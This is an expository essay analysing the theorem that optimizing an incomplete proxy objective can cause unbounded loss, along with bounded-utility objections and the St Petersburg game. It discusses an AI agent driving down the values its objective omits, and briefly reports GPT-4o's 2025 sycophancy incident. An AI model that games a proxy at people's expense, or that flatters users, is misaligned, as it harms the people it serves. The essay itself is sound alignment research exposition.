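# Bounded utility and the worst case of optimizing an incomplete objective

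## Utility functions, their bounds, and objectives that leave things out

An incomplete objective is a goal that covers only part of what the people who set it care about. For example, a university department that wants good research may decide to maximize the number of papers it publishes. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes how the number of papers and the quality of the research tend to rise together at first, until the staff, who have limited time, start raising the number by flooding journals with variations of the same paper. The count leaves out significance and originality, so it keeps rising while the research gets worse.

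Engineers face the same difficulty when they give a goal to a machine. Stuart Russell (2014) observed in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and some of those variables may be things people care about. Twitter's ranking algorithm, which selected posts by predicting replies, retweets and similar reactions, is a real example. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24), and users did not prefer the political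 tweets it picked. These harms were modest, and the company could change the ranking at any time.

A far more capable optimizer with an equally incomplete objective might do much more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the loss can be arbitrarily large, under conditions that rule out any lower bound on human utility. Whether that should worry anyone depends on what a utility number means and what it means for utility to be bounded.

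### True utility and its proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the function that ranks states by all the attributes together. The proxy is the simpler objective given to the optimizer. In the example, the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement quality. Diversity and well-being are unmentioned attributes, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Each attribute has a minimum possible value, written b, and a cost function determines which states the available resources allow. Increasing any attribute takes more resources, so at some point a gain in one requires a sacrifice in another.

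Neth gives a version small enough to work through by hand. True utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit the possible states to those in which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best of these states has x = y ≈ 3.32, with a true utility of about 6.64. Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, and the optimizer's proxy is x alone. Beauty uses up resources and contributes nothing to the proxy, so the optimizer cuts it to 0 and ends at x ≈ 4.25, where true utility is also about 4.25. This is a decline if the world started at x = y = 3, with a true utility of 6, but a slight improvement if it started at x = y = 2, with a true utility of 4.

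The loss for the world that started at x = y = 3 is 1.75 if measured from the status quo. If measured from the best attainable state, the loss is 2.40 wherever the world started. Because the figure depends on the baseline, each loss below includes its baseline.

True utility can include fairness, beauty or anything else that people value. Nobody needs to be able to write it down, and people would have less use for a proxy if they could. When it covers many people, it requires some way of weighing one person's interests against another's, a problem that Neth sets aside.

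A proxy can also go wrong without omitting anything. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a case in which the proxy includes every attribute and gets only the tradeoffs between them wrong, yet maximizing it still takes human value to its lowest point in the feasible region. OpenAI had a much milder weighting problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that together weakened the primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Below, "proxy" alone means an objective that omits some attributes.

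### What a utility number means

In everyday speech "utility" suggests usefulness or pleasure. Decision theorists use the word for a measure of preference that can guide choices under risk. They call a set of possible outcomes, with a probability for each, a lottery. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

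Expected utility theory holds that a rational person prefers the lottery for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry without it 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, while taking it gives 5 for certain, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. Choosing under risk therefore depends on the distances between the utilities as well as the ranking of the outcomes.

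John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to use a person's preferences among lotteries to measure the distances between their utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the method with three holidays. Someone likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. The method is to find the chance of Cardiff at which a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam seems as good to this person as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so on a scale where Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

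Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the preferences must not run in a circle. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison must not change which side the person prefers. The last axiom, continuity, requires roughly that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough. A function that represents preferences in this way is called a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, and "utility" has this sense from here on.

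The choice of 0 and 1 for the holidays was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, and the person would make the same choices. The second scale is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, the same kind of operation that converts Celsius into Fahrenheit. Preferences determine a utility function only up to such transformations. "A loss of 1,000" therefore means nothing by itself, since dividing the whole scale by 1,000 turns it into a loss of 1 without changing any choice.

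A ratio of two differences in utility is meaningful because it is the same on every scale. The added constant cancels out of each difference, and the multiplier cancels out of the ratio. On the first scale, the difference between Bangkok and Amsterdam divided by the difference between Cardiff and Amsterdam is (3/4 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 3/4. On the second, it is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. This ratio is also the chance of Cardiff at which the person would be indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam.

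### Upper and lower bounds

A utility function is bounded above if it never exceeds some fixed number, and bounded below if it never falls below one. Three functions of a single attribute x, which can take any real value, cover the possibilities that matter here.

| Utility function | At x = −10 | At x = 0 | At x = 10 | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −exp(−x) | −22,026 | −1 | −0.00005 | above only, at 0 |
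| exp(x) | 0.00005 | 1 | 22,026 | below only, at 0 |
| 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the logistic function | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.99995 | below at 0, above at 1 |

All three functions increase with x, so they rank states in the same order, but they imply different attitudes to risk. With −exp(−x), utility barely rises once x is high but falls at an accelerating rate as x decreases. The reverse is true for exp(x).

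The values of the bounds are as arbitrary as the rest of the scale, but whether bounds exist is not, because no positive affine transformation can turn a bounded function into an unbounded one. Other order-preserving transformations can change whether a function is bounded. Neth points out that the logistic function maps the unbounded utility u(x) = x into the interval between 0 and 1 while preserving the order of the states. So if utility expressed only a ranking, asking whether it is bounded would be pointless, because either a bounded or an unbounded function could represent the same ranking.

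Whether a utility function is bounded matters when a person chooses among lotteries. Suppose someone at x = 0 is offered a lottery with a 90% chance of x = 1 and a 10% chance of x = −20. If utility is simply x, the lottery has an expected utility of −1.1, compared with 0 for staying put, so the person should refuse. If utility is the logistic function of x, the lottery has an expected utility of about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for staying put, so the person should accept. Under the logistic function, the disaster at x = −20 is hardly worse than x = −10.

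In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) define bounds on value without using units. They measure gains and losses from a fixed baseline. Value is bounded above if there is some gain and some number n such that no finite gain is more than n times as good as that gain. It is bounded below if there is some loss and some n such that no finite loss is more than n times as bad as that loss. So if utility has no lower bound, then for every loss there is another that is a million times worse.

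Utility can have a lower bound that no state of the world reaches. The function exp(x) gets arbitrarily close to 0 as x falls but never reaches it, so there is no worst state. Utility can always fall further, but not by much once x is low. The fall from x = 0 to x = −10 lowers utility by almost 1, and all further falls combined lower it by less than 0.00005. If x had a minimum of 0, the lowest utility would be exp(0) = 1, and the world would reach it when x reached 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true utility strictly increases with every attribute, so if the attributes can always fall further, utility can approach a lower bound but never reach it.

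### Three ways for a loss to be finite

A loss might be finite because utility has a lower bound, because each attribute has a minimum level, or because the optimizer can reach only certain states. These reasons are easy to confuse, but small changes to the example of happiness and beauty show how they differ. In each version, the world starts at x = y = 3 and the optimizer maximizes happiness alone.

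In the original version, true utility, x + y, has no lower bound, but the attribute minimum stops beauty at 0 and so limits the loss from the status quo to 1.75. If the minimum for beauty were −10, true utility would end at about −5.7, and if it were −1,000, at about −995.7. With no minimum, happiness would approach a ceiling of about 4.32 while beauty fell forever, and the loss would have no limit. The resource constraint doesn't prevent this, because it limits how high the attributes can go but not how low. An attribute minimum is not always enough either. If true utility were x + log(y), it would fall without limit as beauty approached 0, even with the minimum at 0.

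In the next case, beauty has no minimum, but the optimizer can move each attribute by at most 2 from its starting value, perhaps because it runs out of time or someone switches it off. Beauty then stops at 1 and happiness at about 4.17, and the loss from the status quo is 0.83. This protection lasts only as long as the limit does, and a more powerful optimizer might not be subject to it.

The final case removes the minimum and the limit on movement, and makes true utility the logistic function of x + y. The optimizer still lowers beauty for ever and takes the world through the same states as when the loss was unlimited. But true utility now sinks from 0.9975 towards 0, so the loss from the status quo can never exceed 0.9975. The lower bound therefore changes how much worse the later states are than the earlier ones, and so which risks of ending up in them would be worth taking.

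A finite loss can still be large. In this last version, the best attainable state has a utility of 0.9987, so the loss from the status quo approaches about 850 times the largest gain available from the same starting point. In the original version, where true utility had no lower bound and beauty could not go below 0, the same ratio was about 2.7.

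## The theorem that optimizing an incomplete objective can be arbitrarily costly

In the example of happiness and beauty, the loss had no limit once beauty had no minimum, though this might depend on the particular numbers used. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a general condition on human values and physical constraints under which optimizing any incomplete proxy causes this kind of loss.

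### The model in full

True utility, U, assigns a number to every possible list of L attribute levels, including lists that could never occur. A state s is feasible if the cost function, C, satisfies C(s) ≤ 0 and no attribute is below its minimum. Both U and C are continuous, meaning they never jump, and strictly increase with each attribute.

A human chooses J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) a proxy that depends only on those J. The proxy must be continuous and strictly increase with each attribute it covers, but it can weigh them in any way. The robot then moves the world along a continuous path through feasible states. The path can be wasteful, as long as the proxy score, given unlimited time, approaches its highest value among feasible states, or grows forever if there is no highest value. In the basic version, the human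 never changes the proxy or interrupts the robot.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set true utility in their content recommendation system equal to the sum of the four attributes and limit the sum of their squares to 100. The best state has every attribute at 5 and a true utility of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, the robot ends with those two at about 7.07 and with diversity and well-being at 0, for a true utility of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, which begins with high diversity and well-being, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy covers.

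With this proxy, though, the fall stops at 14.1, even if the minima are lower. The square of −5 equals the square of 5, so pushing diversity below 0 would use resources instead of freeing them. The example illustrates harm from an incomplete proxy, but unlimited harm requires a cost function under which further cuts keep freeing resources.

### Why the robot runs down whatever the proxy omits

By Theorem 1, if the robot's path converges to a single state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state.

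The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the proxy ignores beauty, and beauty is still above its minimum in the final state. Lowering beauty slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged but reduces the cost, because cost increases with every attribute. Since cost is also continuous, this leaves room for a small increase in some attribute that the proxy covers. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than the final state. But the robot was supposed to end at the highest feasible score, so beauty must have been at its minimum.

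The same trade occurs in Neth's example, where 2^x + 2^y may not exceed 20. At x = y = 3 the world uses only 16 of the 20 units, so the optimizer can raise happiness to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, and true utility rises from 6 to 6.58. After that, more happiness requires less beauty. At x = 4 and y = 2, true utility is back to 6. Cutting beauty from 2 to 1 then frees 2 units, which raise happiness from 4 to only 4.17, and cutting it from 1 to 0 adds less than 0.08 more. People who valued both would refuse those trades, but the optimizer makes them because they improve the proxy.

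The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use true utility. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that is merely correlated with what people value. Suppose people care only about x, and the designers measure y because the two usually rise together. If both draw on the same resources, maximizing y drives x to its minimum, and the correlation that justified the proxy disappears.

The shared budget, however, is essential. If happiness and beauty had separate budgets, cutting beauty would free no resources for happiness, so the optimizer would have no reason to do it. An anonymous reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, complained that the result depends heavily on the assumptions of strict increase and that a cursory reader might think it shows more than it does. The theorem also concerns only the long run and, as Neth notes, does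 not establish how quickly the unmentioned attributes fall.

### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result of running an attribute down to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". If people care only a little about beauty, the best feasible state may have beauty at its minimum. Showing that the robot does harm therefore also requires an assumption about true utility.

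Their assumption is the compactness condition: for every utility level u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. For a set of this kind, compact means closed and bounded. Closed means that the set includes its own edge, which the continuity of C and U guarantees here. Bounded means that no attribute can go off to infinity, upwards or downwards, while the state stays in the set. The condition therefore amounts to a claim about how far the world can change. However low the level u, no attribute can keep rising or falling forever among states that are both affordable and at least as good as u. The attribute minima play no part in this, since the set includes affordable states that lie below them.

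Happiness and beauty satisfy the condition. The budget keeps each below about 4.32, so if their sum must be at least 4, neither can be lower than about −0.32. The states that meet this requirement therefore all lie in a small region. A lower u gives a larger region, but it is always bounded.

Neth gives a case that fails. Let the feasible states be those with x + y ≤ 5, and let true utility be x + 2y. Giving up one unit of x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, and this exchange rate never gets worse. The state with x = −1,000 and y = 1,005 is feasible and has a true utility of 1,010. Optimizing a proxy that consisted of y alone would push x to its minimum, whatever that was, and would thereby maximize true utility.

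### From compactness to unlimited loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization "u-costly" if it is certain to bring true utility down to the level u. On any path where the proxy score converges to its highest possible value, true utility must eventually fall to u or lower and stay there. If the score only comes close to that value repeatedly, true utility must repeatedly fall to u or lower, or come arbitrarily close to u.

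Theorem 2 then states an equivalence. The compactness condition holds if and only if the following is true:

*For every utility level u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that covers fewer than L attributes, and every attribute k that the proxy leaves out, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the minimum of k is below B.*

To prove that compactness implies the statement in italics, fix a level u, a proxy and an unmentioned attribute k, and keep the minima of all the other attributes unchanged. Call a state acceptable if it is affordable, has a true utility of at least u, and respects those other minima. By the compactness condition, the acceptable states form a compact set. If the set is empty, true utility is below u in every state the robot can reach, and nothing remains to prove. Otherwise, by the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a compact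 set reaches its maximum there, so some acceptable state has a proxy score that no other acceptable state exceeds.

We can apply the trade from Theorem 1 to this top-scoring acceptable state by lowering k slightly and using the freed resources for an attribute that the proxy covers. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state. It is feasible as long as k can be lowered, so the required number B is the level of k in the top-scoring acceptable state.

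If the minimum of k is below B, the highest feasible score is higher than the score of any acceptable state. As the robot's score approaches that value, it eventually stays above the best acceptable score, and from then on the world is never in an acceptable state. Because the robot moves only through feasible states, the world is still within the available resources and still meets the other minima. The only requirement it can fail is the one on true utility, so true utility must be below u.

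In the happiness and beauty example, B is 2 for u = 6, the true utility of the world that starts at x = y = 3, because the feasible state with the most happiness and a true utility of at least 6 is x = 4, y = 2. If beauty can fall below 2, maximizing happiness leaves this world worse off than it started. For u = 0, B is about −4.32, and for u = −100 it is about −104.32.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the converse by construction. If the compactness condition fails at some level u, there is an infinite sequence of feasible states, each with utility at least u, along which some attribute goes to positive or negative infinity. They construct an incomplete proxy that keeps increasing along the sequence, and a path that visits the states in order. A robot following this path pushes the proxy as high as it can go, yet true utility keeps returning to at least u.

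The theorem still applies when utility has an upper bound. Suppose true utility is −exp(−x) − exp(−y), which never exceeds 0, and the budget is the same as before. The compactness condition still holds, because utility can stay above a given level only if both attributes stay above some level. At x = y = 3, true utility is about −0.1. If the minimum for beauty is −10, maximizing happiness lowers true utility to about −22,026.

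### When the condition holds

The compactness condition is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee it. These use a quantity they call the sensitivity of an attribute:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is the utility gained from a little more of attribute i, and the denominator is the amount of resources that increase requires. Sensitivity is the utility people get from one more unit of resources spent on the attribute. It falls as the attribute grows if people value each addition less than the one before, or if each addition requires more resources.

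Proposition 1 guarantees compactness if U and C are each a sum of one term per attribute, a unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount, and sensitivity tends to 0 without ever increasing as an attribute grows.

To see why, suppose the world keeps changing in one direction forever. Resources are limited, so some attributes can keep rising only if others fall. As the rising attributes grow, each further unit of resources put into them adds less utility, while each unit taken from the falling attributes removes at least as much utility as it did at the start. Past some point, each unit transferred reduces total utility by at least a fixed amount, so the losses add up without limit.

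Neth's failing case, with true utility x + 2y and cost x + y, has constant sensitivities of 1 and 2, so the losses never begin. In the happiness and beauty example, the sensitivities do tend to 0, but the conditions of Proposition 1 still aren't met. When beauty is very low, another unit of it adds almost nothing to the cost, so its marginal cost has no fixed positive minimum. The example still satisfies the compactness condition, which is possible because Proposition 1's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

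The conditions sound like ordinary diminishing returns, but they also imply that each unit lost reduces utility by at least some fixed amount, however much people have lost already. This follows because sensitivity never increases as an attribute grows, so it never decreases as the attribute shrinks, and each unit has a minimum price. Diminishing returns are easy to believe for gains, but it is much less obvious that each further loss always reduces utility by at least that much, as Proposition 1 assumes.

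Theorem 2 also depends on the proxy never changing and the robot being free to reduce any attribute the proxy doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot held all the unmentioned attributes constant, a suitable proxy would rise only when true utility did. Another NeurIPS reviewer of their paper objected that constancy can itself be undesirable, since if the height of a growing tree is an unmentioned attribute, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back. The paper also considers a human who can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off, but the best policy against the worst possible robot is to switch it off immediately.

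### What "arbitrarily" ranges over

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute has a minimum, and true utility increases with every attribute. In any one world, therefore, true utility cannot fall below its value when all the attributes are at their minima. If true utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, and both have a minimum of 0, it cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the outcome as "arbitrarily low overall utility" and call the robot's states "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", phrases that wrongly suggest a single world getting worse without limit.

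The order of the quantifiers in Theorem 2 resolves the apparent conflict, because the number B comes after the utility level u and may depend on it. For each level of utility, however low, some world has a minimum low enough for the robot to push utility below that level. The much stronger claim that a single B works for every u is false, because a world with a minimum just below that B would still have a lowest possible utility.

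The loss therefore grows without limit only across a series of worlds with ever lower minima. The table compares three such worlds. Each starts at x = y = 3 with a true utility of 6, has a best attainable utility of about 6.64, and contains an optimizer that maximizes happiness alone. The last column gives the loss from the status quo divided by the largest gain possible from the same start.

| Minimum for beauty | True utility at the end | Loss from the status quo | Loss from the best state | Loss from the status quo ÷ largest gain |
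|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.40 | 2.7 |
| −10 | −5.7 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 18 |
| −100 | −95.7 | 101.7 | 102.3 | 158 |

Happiness ends at about 4.25 in the world where beauty stops at 0 and at about 4.32 in the other two. The optimizer lowers beauty from −10 to −100 even though this raises happiness by less than 0.0001.

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reviewers summarized the result as showing, roughly, that an optimal agent will perform arbitrarily poorly if the space contains an arbitrarily poor area. That is a fair description. How much damage an incomplete objective could do in the actual world depends on how low the omitted attributes can go and how bad things would be there, which are empirical questions that Theorem 2 does not settle. The theorem would apply to a single world in its strongest form only if some unmentioned attribute had no minimum. That attribute could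 then fall below every B, so true utility in that world would eventually fall below any given level.

Whether a utility function satisfies the compactness condition can depend on its values at states that nobody could reach. In the world where neither attribute can fall below 0, compare two true utility functions. One is x + y everywhere. The other equals x + y when the sum is at least 0 and exp(x + y) − 1 when the sum is negative, so it flattens out and never falls below −1. Both are continuous and strictly increasing, and they agree about every feasible state, so the optimizer does the same thing in both cases and people lose the same 1.75 from the status quo. Yet the plain sum satisfies the compactness condition and the flattened function violates it. The losses differ only in worlds with lower minima. As the minima fall, the loss from the status quo grows without limit for the plain sum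 but can never exceed 7 for the flattened function.

### Neth's objections to the compactness condition

Neth argues that the compactness condition is in one way too weak and in another too strong to explain why proxies fail.

It is too weak because it can hold even when optimizing the proxy raises true utility. In the world that starts at x = y = 2, with beauty's minimum at 0, maximizing happiness raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25. This is consistent with Theorem 2. For u = 4, B is about −0.26, so the theorem guarantees a loss from the status quo only if beauty can fall below that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that an unmentioned attribute needs a sufficiently low minimum. But in their introduction they make a stronger claim, that any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off from any starting state. Neth's example is a counterexample to that claim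 as it stands.

The compactness condition is too strong because, as Neth proves, it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Suppose that true utility is never less than some number m. Then the requirement that U(s) ≥ m excludes nothing, so the set in the condition, with u = m, consists of all the feasible states. That set isn't compact, because we can start from any feasible state and lower an attribute without limit. Lowering an attribute uses fewer resources, so every state along the way remains feasible. The condition must hold for every u, so its failure at u = m is enough to violate it.

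The condition thus excludes the logistic function of x + y, even though this function ranks states exactly as x + y does and maximizing happiness from x = y = 3 leaves people worse off according to both functions. Neth concludes that a condition that covers only one of these functions does not capture what makes proxies fail. He proposes replacement conditions under which the world can be at its best, or no worse than it is now, only if at least one neglected attribute stays above its minimum.

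This objection is strongest if the aim is to explain why proxies do harm at all. A proof that the harm can be unlimited has to assume something that rules out a lower bound on utility. Utility can't fall below its lower bound, so the conclusion of Theorem 2 is false for any function that has one. But having no lower bound is not enough to meet the condition. The function x + 2y has no lower bound, yet it fails the condition in Neth's example with the budget x + y ≤ 5.

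The objection also bears on how much the theorem assumes about utility. Neth proves that every positive affine transformation of utility preserves the compactness condition, but some transformations that preserve the ranking of states do not. The same is true of the existence of bounds. Anyone who accepts that optimizing an incomplete objective could be arbitrarily costly must therefore accept a claim about how people should weigh risks of terrible outcomes, as well as a claim about which outcomes are worse.

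More recent work has obtained catastrophe results with bounded utility. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe under almost any fixed objective that evaluates outcomes, even though the designer's true reward always lies between −1 and 1. The results in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* also cover only bounded value functions. "Catastrophe" here means a fall below some threshold on a finite scale. Only Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger conclusion, that the possible loss has no finite limit, requires utility without a lower bound. Neth notes that unbounded utility functions also cause problems when people choose under uncertainty.

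## The St Petersburg game and the continuity axiom

The problems that unbounded utility causes under uncertainty go back to the St Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713. Philosophers and economists usually discuss the game as an argument that utility has an upper bound. Replacing its prizes with harms gives an argument that utility also has a lower bound. If that argument is sound, no reasonable utility function satisfies the compactness condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires.

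### The game and Bernoulli's answer

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2^n dollars: $2 for heads on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so a person who maximized expected money would pay any price to play once. Yet half of all games pay $2, three quarters pay no more than $4, and only one in 512 pays over $1,000.

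The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports that Gabriel Cramér, who in 1728 replaced the die in Nicolaus's version with a coin, suggested that money beyond 10 or 20 million coins would give him no more pleasure. If every prize above 2^24 dollars (about 16.8 million) is worth only as much as 2^24 dollars, the first 24 flips each contribute $1 to the expected value and all later flips together contribute $1, so the game is worth $25.

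Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed in 1738 that the utility of wealth is its logarithm. His paper appeared in the journal of the academy of sciences in St Petersburg, which gave the game its name. For a player with no other money, the expected utility is the sum of ln(2^n)/2^n over all n, which is ln 4, so the player values the game the same as a certain $4.

Unlike Cramér's capped utility, logarithmic utility has no upper bound, although it rises more and more slowly. The mathematician Karl Menger argued in 1934 that larger prizes therefore bring the paradox back. *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters, 2011) describes Menger's version of the game, in which a player who first gets heads on flip n ends up with exp(2^n) times their starting wealth.

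| First heads on flip | Probability | Original prize | Final wealth in Menger's game, as a multiple of starting wealth | Gain in logarithmic utility in Menger's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 54.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 2,981 | 8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 8.9 million | 16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | 79 trillion | 32 |

Each row adds 1 to the expected gain in utility, just as each row of the original game adds $1 to the expected winnings. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the general point in 1951 that if utility rises without limit, then for every n some prize has a utility of 2^n, and a game with those prizes has infinite expected utility.

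Peters thinks Menger's argument fails because Menger left out the price of the ticket. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so by Bernoulli's criterion a player would never pay their entire wealth for a ticket. Paying a great deal is not reckless either, since even the worst result multiplies the player's wealth by more than seven. Both points are correct, but they concern the price, and the game's expected utility is still infinite. Someone with logarithmic utility would give up 99.99% of their wealth even for a ticket that gave a one-in-a-billion chance of playing and otherwise nothing.

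### From the game to a bound on utility

The game's conflict with the continuity axiom is harder to dismiss than its seemingly excessive valuation, which a person could simply accept. The axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse than B.

Suppose utility has no upper bound, and set the utility of the status quo to 0. For every positive integer n, choose an outcome with utility at least 2^n. Let G be the lottery that gives the nth of these outcomes with probability 1/2^n. Every outcome of G has finite utility.

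A shortened version of G stops after N flips and leaves the player with the status quo if heads hasn't come up by then. It has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of at least N. G never turns out worse than the shortened version and sometimes turns out better, so G is better. Since N can be as large as we like, G is better than getting any one outcome for certain. For example, an outcome with a utility of 1,000 is worse than the version that stops after 1,001 flips, which is worse than G.

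Now mix G with the status quo, so that the player gets G with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. This mixture is better than the same mixture with the shortened version in place of G, and that second mixture has an expected utility of at least pN. If p is one in a million and the alternative has a utility of 100, any N above 100 million is enough to show that the mixture with G is better. A smaller p or a better alternative only requires a larger N. The same holds if the player risks something terrible instead of the status quo, because that subtracts a fixed amount, which a larger N can offset.

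Every mixture that contains G is therefore better than every single outcome. Let A be G, B the outcome with a utility of 100, and C the status quo. Continuity requires some mixture of G and the status quo to be worse than B, but every such mixture is better than B.

The derivation assumes that people rank lotteries with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, that they prefer one lottery to another if it is sometimes better and never worse, that G is among the lotteries they rank, and that continuity applies to G. Anyone who accepts all four premises must conclude that utility has an upper bound.

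Similarly, suppose that utility has no lower bound. For every n, choose an outcome with a utility of at most −2^n, and let H give the nth outcome with probability 1/2^n. For example, H could inflict 2^n days of severe pain on someone for whom each additional day is as bad as the last. If H stopped after N flips, its expected utility would be at most −N. H is worse than that for every N, so it is worse than any single outcome. The person in the example should therefore prefer a million years of pain for certain to playing H, even though H has a 31/32 chance of inflicting at most 32 days.

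Every mixture that contains H is also worse than every single outcome, however small the chance of H and however good the other possibility. Let A be a wonderful outcome and B a mildly bad one. Continuity requires some mixture of A and H to be better than B, but again there isn't one. So the four premises, applied to H instead of G, imply that utility has a lower bound.

This proves that a lower bound exists but not where it lies. The distance from the status quo down to the bound could be a trillion times the utility lost in the worst disaster in history, and all four premises would still hold. The proof also doesn't derive one bound from the other, since G involves only good outcomes and H only bad ones. Someone could accept the premises for G and reject them for H, but would need a reason for the difference, because nothing in the premises distinguishes gains from losses.

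### Which axiom systems force a bound

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among those that entail bounded utility. The axioms entail this only if they cover lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose they cover only finite lotteries, and let utility equal money, with no limit on gains or debts. Any three lotteries A, B and C, ranked in that order, then have finite expected utilities a > b > c. A mixture that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has an expected utility of pa + (1 − p)c, which is above b when p is close to 1 and below b when p is close to 0. So continuity holds even though utility is unbounded in both directions. G and H don't violate continuity because the person doesn't rank them.

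*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that, because of this restriction, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't prove that someone who satisfies its axioms will maximize expected utility when a lottery has infinitely many outcomes. Proving this requires a further assumption.

The statistician Leonard Savage made such an assumption in 1954. He used axioms to derive both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. The axioms require the person to rank all acts, including those with infinitely many outcomes. Savage's seventh postulate, P7, extends the theory to acts of this kind. Roughly, it requires that if someone likes an act f at least as much as every outcome that an act g could have, they like f at least as much as g. The same holds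 with "at most" in place of "at least".

Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage had not foreseen that his axioms imply a bounded utility function. Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered this later. Fishburn published the result in 1970, and Savage added a footnote about it to the second edition of his book.

The bound follows from P7 by a short argument. Suppose again that utility has no upper bound, so that the person must rank G. Let G+ be the same as G except that heads on the first flip brings a somewhat better outcome. G is better than every outcome, so it is better than everything that G+ could yield. By P7, G is at least as good as G+. But G+ is better than G in half of all cases and identical in the rest, so Savage's other postulates make G+ strictly better, which is a contradiction. A similar argument,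 which worsens the first outcome of H and applies the other half of P7, rules out utility with no lower bound.

Expected utility can't distinguish G from G+, since it is infinite for both. The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two options state by state instead. His relative expected utility is the sum of pᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of state i, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the utilities of the two options in that state. If G+ improves the first outcome by 1, its relative expected utility over G is 1/2, which gives the intuitive ranking. The method also works for H, where worsening the first outcome by 1 gives −1/2.

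Colyvan's rule fails for other pairs of games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Martin Peterson, who considers two games that each offer a free St Petersburg game as a bonus, one for heads on the second flip and the other for heads on the third. The first is clearly better because its bonus is twice as likely, but the rule's calculation requires subtracting infinity from infinity. The rule also leaves G better than every individual outcome, so it doesn't restore continuity.

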